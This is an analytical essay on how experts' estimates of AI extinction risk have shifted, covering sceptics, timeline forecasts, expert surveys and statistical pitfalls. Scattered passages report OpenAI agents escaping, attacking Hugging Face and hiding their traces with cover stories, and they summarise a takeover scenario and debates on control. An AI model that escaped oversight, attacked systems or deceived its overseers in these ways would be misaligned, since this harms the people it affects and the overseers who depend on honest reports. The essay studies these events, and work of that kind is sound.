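Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, worries about AI much more than LeCun does. He signed the 2023 pause letter but not the Statement on AI Risk, and he wondered why anyone who believed in an existential risk was "working on this at all", according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). In October 2026 he warned that AI would lead to deaths and that the companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

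Marcus still rejects the claim that AI will cause human extinction in the near future. After the television presenter Anderson Cooper interviewed Jacob Coxon, Marcus (2026) responded in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He accepts that Coxon's posts are good evidence of what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, but he sees less reason to think those people are experts on how the world works outside their technical field.

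Marcus breaks the extinction story into steps. Machines would have to try to take over, which he doesn't expect "at present nor anytime soon". They would have to be superintelligent, which he thinks will presumably happen eventually, and people would have to fail to unplug them. He grants all of this for the sake of argument, but says someone must still explain how a hostile superintelligence would annihilate the whole human species. He has never seen anyone who warns of extinction do this with "nuance and sophistication".

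He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the best attempt so far. He praises it as entertaining science fiction and a call to take AI risk seriously, but finds its account of human extinction weak. He thinks people who predict doom underestimate humanity and know nothing about how war works, even though they imagine a war between people and machines.

Marcus is right that human extinction would be extremely hard to bring about. People live on every continent and on thousands of islands, and some spend months in submarines. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population, and the survivors rebuilt. Anyone who predicts that nobody will survive needs to explain what happens to the last few million people, and most who predict it give this little attention.

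AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is probably the most thorough attempt to provide the detail Marcus wants. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030, and "most are dead within hours" (quoted in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, 2025). Drones then hunt down the survivors. The story is coherent, but it does not show that every step would work. A responsible writer who could show this would not publish it, so Marcus will probably never get the level of detail he wants, whether or not the danger is real.

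Yudkowsky and others also reply that people can predict a defeat without predicting how it will happen. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can be sure of losing but can't say which move will decide the game. If the beginner could, they would be as good as the grandmaster. On this view, people should expect to be unable to say how a much cleverer AI would defeat them.

In the chess comparison, both players start with the same pieces. A grandmaster with only a king and a pawn could well lose to a beginner with a full set. A superintelligence would start without an army or factories of its own, and however clever it was, it would still have to wait for experiments to run and machines to arrive. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how far intelligence can make up for a lack of resources, and on whether people would hand resources over, as they do in the scenarios where doom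 comes slowly and without a war.

Marcus's argument is only about extinction, and his title gives a deadline of 2030. It doesn't rule out an AI that kills half of humanity, or one that takes control permanently and leaves people alive, though either would be a catastrophe. He also believes that doom talk has enriched the AI companies, but that has no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

### AI as normal technology

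In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that people should treat AI as a tool and not as a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI changes the world slowly, even when it improves quickly in the laboratory. A hospital has to find a use for a new model, test it, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulator. This can take decades, and people decide at every stage how much to let the machine do. An AI normally has to work well in small jobs before anyone trusts it with large ones, so a system that followed orders as literally as Bostrom's paperclip maker would fail long before it ran a factory. They concluded that people could stay in control without drastic policies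 or technical breakthroughs. LeCun also expects slow change. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reports him saying that new technologies have historically taken 15 years to deliver their promised gains in productivity.

*AI as Normal Technology* predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A LessWrong post, *AI is not normal technology*, disputes both predictions. If AI does become far better at persuasion, it could weaken people's resistance to handing over control. The post accepts that the paper is probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but its author thinks the better question is whether AI will change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

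The summer's break-ins exposed a bigger gap in the argument. Hospitals and their regulators can slow the use of AI, but they have no say over what a developer does with a model before release. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so no customers were using them.

In a September 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that they had paid too little attention to what can go wrong while companies are developing and testing a model. They said they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underplayed the "jaggedness" of AI, its tendency to be brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, and so had underestimated how quickly it could become good at hacking.

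They still reject the idea that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic. They want to identify specific risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, and build defences against each. They think companies would do more good by spending their next dollar on control than on alignment. Control means measures that limit what an AI can do even if its aims are bad. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and standards for how the companies run themselves. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up with AI's growing abilities.

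People who expect a superintelligence to be hostile will object that nobody can list the specific risks in advance. Defences against known kinds of attack may not help against one that only a superintelligence would think of. Kapoor and Narayanan's approach makes most sense if AI improves gradually enough for each new danger to appear first in a mild form.

Kapoor and Narayanan think this is what happened in 2026. The public found out about rogue agents while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were "incompetent at hiding their traces". People reacted fiercely, and Kapoor and Narayanan credit the safety community with keeping up the pressure. If that pattern continues, people will have time to learn from small failures before they face a large one.

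The incidents support this view, but they can't show that the pattern will last. People caught these agents partly because the agents covered their tracks badly, and better models may be better at concealment. The cover stories that staff described to Axios in November suggest this has already begun. A warning also helps only if companies act on it. The first escapes at OpenAI, in May, did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

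### Which sceptical claims has AI overtaken?

The sceptics' predictions about what AI couldn't do have held up less well than their other arguments. In a 2022 podcast with Lex Fridman, LeCun said that not even a "GPT-5000" would learn from text that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table, reasoning that this was too obvious for anyone to have written down. Language models were answering such questions correctly by the following year.

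LeCun also had a mathematical argument, which he presented in talks in 2023. A language model writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, the probability that an answer of n tokens stays on course is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of error, the chance that a 10,000-token answer contains no errors is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. That chance falls as the answer gets longer.

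The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from one. But newer models check their work and go back when they notice a mistake, so an early error doesn't have to ruin the answer. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how well this can work, since one uncorrected error can invalidate an entire proof. In May 2026, six months before that proof, LeCun was still pointing to limits in how current models reason, according to Axios.

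Marcus made similar claims in slides for a 2023 talk. He wrote that AI still struggled with abstraction, gave arithmetic as an example, and said that people reason about the world while current systems "have to hope for the best". That no longer describes systems that prove theorems mathematicians had failed to prove. He also repeated his 2012 line that deep learning was a better ladder, but a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so this claim could still be right, but deep learning has gone much further than he suggested.

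Four of the sceptics' arguments don't depend on any limit to AI's abilities:

- Machines have no evolved wish for power (LeCun).
- Engineers can build safe rules into them (LeCun).
- Nobody has explained how AI would kill everyone (Marcus).
- Organisations hand over control slowly and can stop (Narayanan and Kapoor).

Evidence about how AI systems and companies behave would weaken these arguments, and the break-ins have already weakened LeCun's two and the last one. An AI could prove every open conjecture in mathematics without refuting any of them.

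In their companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against judging their thesis by a single product. Interest in the thesis surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. They call this "strange", because one release provides little evidence about AI's long-term course. The same caution applies to abandoning the thesis because of one impressive proof, though the evidence of faster progress in 2026 comes from much more than one model.

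### Later is not the same as safer

Some apparent disagreements about AI's danger are really about timing. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan's comments seem to allow for AI that can replace people in much of what they do within a few decades. If so, he and the people he criticises may expect similar machines and disagree mainly about how soon they will come and how well people will control them.

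Suppose someone is certain that superintelligence will arrive eventually and thinks there is a 30% chance that it ends in catastrophe. After a disappointing year for AI progress, they cut their estimate of the chance that it arrives by 2030 from 50% to 20%. The risk of a catastrophe from a superintelligence built by 2030 then falls from 15% to 6%, but the overall risk stays at 30% unless people use the extra years to make AI safer.

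Many people missed this distinction after GPT-5 came out. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan said that the idea of imminent human-level AI was "now effectively proven wrong". In December 2025, MIT Technology Review published interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance.

Most of them had moved their expected dates back slightly, according to *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which reprints the opening of the article. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. But they were no less committed to their cause. Russell said that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that experts had once expected human-level AI in many decades, and that most now expected it in anything from a few years to 20. She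 thought that even a 30-year wait would justify having a lot of people working on the problem.

Russell was already worried in 2016, when he told Etzioni's poll that superintelligence was more than 25 years away. A critic who suspects these people of holding a view that no evidence can change would therefore be wrong about him. Slow progress would be strong evidence against the view of someone like Coxon, who warned of doom by the end of the decade, but not against Russell's.

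Kokotajlo's forecasts show how much expected dates can change without worry decreasing. AI 2027 described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They had published the scenario in April 2025, 21 months before the start of 2027 and 33 months before its end. Dividing both by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

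By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029. He means AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The gap between 2027 and 2029 somewhat overstates how much he changed his mind, because the scenario described one possible course of events, not his median forecast. He moved the date forward again within months, as the table shows. Eli Lifland, his colleague at the AI Futures Project, has consistently expected an automated coder later than Kokotajlo has.

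| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Turn of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain the April change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They forecast coding ability partly by extrapolating the length of task AI can complete, as measured by METR. After seeing new models, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of this length's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered the length of task he thought an automated coder would need to handle, from three years of human work to one. Getting from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at his new rate this second change alone brought his forecast forward by more than six months.

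*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives ranges as well as medians for the arrival of the automated coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together and share a model, but the late ends of their ranges are about 40 years apart. Kokotajlo put an 80% chance on the automated coder arriving between January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's range was June 2027 to October 2070.

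The biggest revision came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). They used METR's report on Anthropic to estimate that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from their model, by co-author Kokotajlo, had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. This milestone is harder than the automated coder, because it requires that a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

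Kokotajlo and his colleagues may have overreacted, since they relied most on a single report whose best evidence Anthropic had redacted. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up in progress, from all causes, was as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. But they have changed their dates in both directions as evidence came in, as good forecasters should. They changed them in 2026 because of evidence about how fast AI is improving, not about how dangerous it would be.

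## Have experts as a group moved, and how far can their numbers be trusted?

Hinton and Bengio are prominent in this debate partly because they changed their minds in public. A researcher who was slightly worried in 2016 and is still slightly worried today isn't news, so famous cases can't show whether experts in general have become more afraid. To find that out, someone has to ask the same kind of people the same question more than once. AI Impacts has done this for longer than anyone else, but its latest published answers date from October 2023.

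### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2016 AI Impacts wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 of them (about 21%) replied. AI Impacts asked them to suppose that machines can one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the median researcher gave 20% to "extremely good" and 5% to "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)".

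AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and again in October 2023, a few months after the Statement on AI Risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 738 people took part in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, or 17% and 15% of those contacted. The median estimate for the worst outcome was 5% both times.

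In the year AI doom became front-page news, the median researcher's answer was the same as in 2016. The average fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. On this question, AI researchers became a little less worried in the same months that Hinton and Bengio began to warn the public.

AI Impacts also asked researchers more directly for the probability that a stated cause would wipe out humanity or leave it disempowered just as permanently and almost as badly. It randomly assigned each researcher one of several wordings of the question. The preprint of the same paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the results for each wording.

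| Cause in the question | 2022: median (average) | 2022: people | 2023: median (average) | 2023: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% (15.7%) | 149 | 5% (16.2%) | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 10% (20.5%) | 162 | 10% (19.4%) | 661 |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | Not asked | – | 5% (14.4%) | 655 |

The averages are two to three times the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. A median can also hide small changes in opinion because people tend to give round numbers. If many researchers answer exactly 5%, many of them have to change their answers before the median reaches 6%. But the averages in the table barely moved either.

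Researchers did not raise the odds they gave the worst outcome, but other answers did change. Between 2016 and 2022, the median probability they gave an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20% to 10%. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% to 68%, and then to 70% in 2023. Nearly all of this change happened before ChatGPT was released.

The biggest change in 2023 was in timing. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2047, while the 2022 survey had put that date at 2060, only a year different from the 2016 survey. The question about outcomes asked respondents to assume that such machines arrive, so an earlier date would raise their estimates of the risk only if they thought it left too little time to prepare, and apparently most didn't.

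In 2023 AI Impacts invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, but those from the original two gave very similar answers to the rest. A separate 2019 survey, which Grace and colleagues also describe, is a better reason for caution in comparing the three rounds. It went to 2,652 authors at the same two conferences, and the 524 who replied gave "extremely bad" outcomes a median probability of 2%. Nobody had a good reason to be less afraid of AI in 2019 than in 2016, so a gap of three percentage points between two such surveys may mean nothing.

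AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024. Grace's *FAQ*, which defends the surveys' methods, described the results as "coming soon", but AI Impacts does not appear to have published them. The best series on expert opinion therefore ends almost three years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Asking researchers for their biggest worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict all this. Only 3% of the answers to its question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" were about existential risk. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and lost jobs (7%) all came up more often. In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers and got 4,260 usable responses. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Grace puts it at 4%, which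 fits the number of usable responses.

The two results are compatible, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about fake videos, which already exist. The 3% is the share who put existential risk first, and it is a poor measure of how many take it seriously. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted "alignment and control" as a separate worry, and another 4% named that.

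AI Impacts' respondents had similar priorities when asked about everyday harms. In 2023, 86% of them thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario listed. Researchers in both surveys were also optimistic overall. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and in AI Impacts' survey, 68% thought superhuman AI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones.

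The survey challenges the impression that the Statement on AI Risk gave of the field. In mid-2024, a year after the Statement, most AI researchers did not regard extinction as the main thing to worry about. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. That goes slightly beyond the survey answers, since a person can worry most about lost jobs and still expect superintelligence.

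### Superforecasters against experts

Professional forecasters give much lower numbers than AI researchers. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts estimated the chances of various disasters, explained their reasoning to each other and revised their forecasts. Grace and colleagues quote the tournament's median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 as 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

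The tournament had few AI experts, so their figure is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49% to 10%, so a different handful of AI experts could easily have produced a median of 1% or 8%. The superforecasters' interval is 0.10% to 0.75%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also reports tournament medians of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, which are easy to confuse with the AI figures but cover extinction from any cause, including nuclear war and disease.

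Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. Comments below the announcement suggest one reason for the gap between the groups. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, who have worried about AI for years, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to drop out (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters). Those who signed up and stayed were probably unusually willing to spend months debating doomsday scenarios.

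The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at about 0.12%. Intelligent people can therefore disagree by a factor of more than 150 even after hearing each other's arguments. Because the organisers chose people from opposite camps, the gap doesn't measure how common either view is.

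Some of the tournament's easier predictions can now be checked. Of its 172 questions, 38 had known answers when the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. For example, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four such measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

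The other answers don't support the conclusion that the experts are also right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did worse than a simple rule that extends the current trend. A participant's accuracy on these questions had no clear relation to how likely they thought doom was.

The superforecasters' mistakes about AI still matter for their estimate of extinction, because that estimate depended on slow progress. They gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 AI would be able to fully replace human labour or would change the economy as profoundly. When they assumed that very capable AI would arrive by then, their estimate of extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled, which would take it from 0.38% to over 1.5%. So they disagreed with the experts partly about how fast AI would improve,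 which the superforecasters have predicted badly so far.

AI researchers' forecasts of how fast AI will advance have also been unreliable. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents' forecast date for machines that beat people at every task shifted by 13 years, so at least one of the two forecasts must be far off.

### Two surveys from 2026

In February 2026, people invited to a summit of leaders in existential risk and AI safety estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25%, with estimates ranging from 5% to 95%. That median is five times the 5% from 2023, but this comparison alone doesn't show that expert fear has risen fivefold.

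The comparison doesn't work, because the two surveys had different respondents. AI Impacts asked everyone it could reach who had published in certain places, most of whom had never thought hard about the subject. The summit's organisers invited people who worked on existential risk, most of whom had chosen that career because they already thought the risk was high. The summit survey also asked a different question, which covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, including nuclear war. Nobody asked the same 59 people in 2023, so their 25% could be a rise, a fall or no change. One of them put extinction below 10% but saw a large chance of disempowerment, which they didn't think would necessarily make the future bad.

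The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is better suited to measuring change, because the institute asks its panel new questions every few months. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. They gave one estimate for slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another for rapid progress, in which it by then matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians but not the number of respondents or the response rate.

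| AI kills over 10% of people by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are conditional estimates, so a single risk figure also needs the probability of each scenario. Suppose, to keep it simple, that slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities. An expert who gives rapid progress a 20% chance gets a total risk by 2100 of

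0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

Then the expert sees a year of startling results and raises the chance of rapid progress to 50%. The total becomes

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%

The expert's overall risk estimate has risen by two-thirds, and a newspaper could truthfully report that they are much more worried. But they still think slow progress carries a 2% risk and rapid progress a 10% risk.

The example is simplified. The panel has more than these two scenarios, and combining medians is only approximate, because the person with the median answer for slow progress may not be the person with the median answer for rapid progress. But the example probably describes a good part of what happened in 2026. Christiano and the AI Futures Project both cited faster progress when they revised their forecasts, and faster progress alone is enough reason to raise p(doom).

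The panel's experts put the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 62%, compared with 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Most of these experts think a major AI disaster is likely, but not one that kills a tenth of humanity. Their figures leave out a takeover that kills few people, which would count as severe disempowerment under AI Impacts' question.

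The panellists answered before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and before the September staff warnings. If the institute asks them the same question again, the difference in their answers will show how much those events changed their minds.

### What divides the experts?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 (10%) answered. Their opinions fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, expected future systems to have no goals of their own, and thought people could switch off any that misbehaved. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and expected a drive for self-preservation to emerge on its own.

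Respondents agreed more than these clusters suggest. Most (77%) thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. But 43% thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. Some must have agreed with both statements about catastrophic risk, which is consistent because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

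Field also tested how well respondents knew AI safety terms. "Instrumental convergence" is the technical name for the idea behind Hinton's subgoal argument, and 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of the term, which can't be right if 37% knew at least a little about it.) The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such terms. Field concludes that people who want to communicate AI safety should start by explaining its concepts.

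The link between knowledge and worry may exist because reading about AI safety makes people worried, or because worried people read about AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship in the subject, so they would know its jargon and worry about AI's dangers whichever explanation is true. Field's test also measures vocabulary more than understanding. A researcher who has never heard the phrase "instrumental convergence" could still know the argument from Russell's example of the coffee robot. LeCun knows the argument, since he debated it with Russell, but it didn't convince him.

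An experiment would separate the two explanations better, and an event at Harvard in March 2026 came close to one. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after an hour-long event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave a short talk, and Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI will cause extinction or severe disempowerment if companies carry on largely unimpeded.

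The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer at all, but 29 went up and only 6 went down. Prior knowledge made a big difference to who moved:

| How much they had heard about the topic | People | Went up | Went down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
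| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Hearing the argument does seem to make newcomers more worried, at least for an evening. But the pattern among people who already knew the subject differs from Field's. Before the event, those who knew a lot were no more worried than those who knew little, and afterwards they were less worried. The ten self-described experts had presumably heard Soares's points before. Only two of them changed their minds, and both became less worried.

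Kestin and Soares took the second measurement straight after the event, so their results don't show how long the effect lasted. The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on the topic, and its members started out ten times as worried as the median AI researcher in 2023. The study does show that a good speaker can raise a newcomer's p(doom) within an hour. That could be because the argument is strong and most people haven't heard it, or because an hour isn't long enough to find its weaknesses.

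### Wording, silence and shared mistakes

The median answers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey are logically inconsistent. Researchers put the risk from losing control of AI at 10% and the risk from AI in general at 5%, but losing control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so its risk can't be higher than the overall risk. No individual contradicted themselves, since each person saw only one wording. Adding a few words about how disaster might happen apparently doubled the median.

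Wording affects estimates of timing even more. Researchers expected machines to be able to do every *task* better than people by 2047, but every *job* only by 2116, even though the two events are nearly the same.

The largest recorded effect of how the question is asked comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's work with members of the public. The institute gave some college graduates examples of very unlikely events, such as dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and had them answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who answered in percentages. A drop that large would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

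Grace doubts that researchers' answers are so fragile. She argues that someone who means one in a million but feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and have had time to compare it with other small risks, also give slightly higher answers than the rest. Both replies are reasonable but indirect. The next survey could easily test whether the lightning example changes researchers' answers by giving it to half of the respondents.

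Most people who receive these surveys never answer, so the results would exaggerate the field's concern if worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and by describing the subject in its invitation only as the future of AI progress. In 2023, 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few could have quit over the questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer, 5%, as everyone else.

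That is convincing evidence that activists did not produce the 5%. It also means that many of the respondents had barely considered the question before the survey. Only about one in ten had a particular interest in it. The 5% is therefore a fair measure of what AI researchers say when asked, but it is not based on thousands of separate investigations.

Reporters have made the figure sound more precise than it is. The survey question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, but Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines in early January 2024 about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Grace accepts that nobody knows how respondents divided their 5% between extinction and disempowerment, and some respondents wrote in comments that they had other outcomes in mind.

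Large samples also give less protection against error than people expect. Averaging many guesses works well when the errors are independent, because some guesses are too high, others are too low, and they cancel out. In the persuasion tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. But AI researchers go to the same conferences, read the same news and use the same models, so many of their errors point the same way. If any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of n guesses is

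σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

where σ² is the variance of one person's error. With a correlation of just 0.2, the average of 2,778 guesses has a variance of about 0.2σ², the same as the average of five independent guesses. Nobody knows the true correlation, but the tournament's experts and superforecasters both underestimated how quickly AI would learn mathematics, so it is probably well above zero.

Forecasters' incentives to be accurate are weak or distorted. Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so the Forecasting Research Institute paid people partly for predicting what other participants would predict, which can reward conformity as much as insight. People may also adjust their estimates to suit whoever will see them. In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a reader speculated that people give lower figures when their names will be attached and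 may be swayed by knowing who is running the survey. AI Impacts took money from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both have a strong interest in AI risk. Grace replies that she could easily have found the money elsewhere, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 making the sample less biased if the aim was to bias the survey.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

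Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They considered three ways of justifying a probability. There are no past cases of superintelligence to count, as an insurer would, and no theory predicts what AI will do in the way physics predicts an asteroid's path. That leaves personal judgement, and they see no reason why a government should restrict people's freedom because of someone else's judgement when nobody can check it.

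A good track record doesn't help much, in their view, because forecasting contests can't reveal who exaggerates very small risks. Suppose an event has a 0.1% chance of happening and a forecaster always says 2% for events of that kind. After twenty such forecasts, probably none of the events will have happened, and the forecaster's score will look excellent. The same person's 2% for extinction would then also be twenty times too high, but their score wouldn't show it.

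O'Donovan and colleagues object to probability questions for a different reason. They think such questions present researchers as having special knowledge of the future, and hide the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science.

Grace answers that policymakers can't avoid guessing. Even a government that leaves AI alone is betting that the risk is small, and if nobody states a probability, nobody can examine that guess. She adds that people used to dismiss the danger by saying that no one who works in AI was worried about it. The surveys have shown that this is false, which is useful to know even if the 5% is wrong.

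The two sides are closer than they sound. Grace says the forecasts are rough and should usually prompt serious investigation rather than action based on the exact figures. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Both positions allow for measures that would be worthwhile even if the risk were 0.4%, the superforecasters' figure. Requiring companies to report dangerous incidents may well be one such measure. A ban on training more capable models is much more expensive, and could be worthwhile if the risk is 25% but not if it is 0.4%. The surveys can't settle which figure is right, so a politician can't justify supporting or opposing a ban just by citing one of them.

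### How much is a change of mind worth?

A rational forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of their own next revision. If they already expect to be more worried next year, they have a reason to be more worried now. In probability theory, today's estimate p has to equal the average of tomorrow's possible estimates:

p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀

Here q is the chance that alarming evidence turns up, p₁ is the estimate if it does, and p₀ is the estimate if it doesn't. Suppose a researcher has a p(doom) of 10%, thinks there is a 90% chance that next year's models will misbehave badly, and expects to say 15% if they do. The alarming case alone contributes 0.9 × 15%, or 13.5%, to the average. Since p₀ can't be negative, it can't bring the average back down to 10%, so she should raise her estimate today.

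She can think a small rise in her estimate is likely if an unlikely but larger fall balances it, but she can't expect the estimate to rise on average. For example, if her estimate is 10%, she might see a 90% chance that it will rise to 11% and a 10% chance that it will fall to 1%, which average to exactly 10%.

The audience at Harvard seems to have broken this rule. People who go to hear a speaker who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* can guess which way he will argue, and should allow for that in their answers before he starts. Yet 29 of the 35 people who changed their answers raised them. Either his arguments were better than nearly everyone had expected, or people were reacting to an hour with a persuasive speaker.

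The rule also helps decide how much weight to give a famous conversion. Other people can learn from a revision when it follows evidence that could have gone the other way. GPT-4 might have been a disappointment, and Bengio would then have had no reason to move his dates earlier. Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their dates both later and earlier, as the rule would lead us to expect. But when someone converts because of an argument that has been in print for decades, the conversion mostly shows when they started paying attention.

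Experts who change their minds because of the same event should not be counted as separate pieces of evidence. If ten researchers become more worried because of the Hugging Face attack, the new evidence is one attack. Their agreement helps to show that people who understand the technology find it alarming, but anyone who has already taken the attack into account should not change their view ten times as much because ten researchers did.

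### Which changes are real?

Only some of the apparent trends come from asking similar people the same thing twice.

| Comparison | Similar people? | Same question? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers' median for the worst outcome, 2016 to 2023 | Yes | Yes | 5% in all three rounds |
| AI researchers' average for the worst outcome, 2022 to 2023 | Yes | Yes | Down from 14% to 9% |
| AI researchers who want more priority for safety research, 2016 to 2023 | Yes | Nearly | Up from 49% to 70% |
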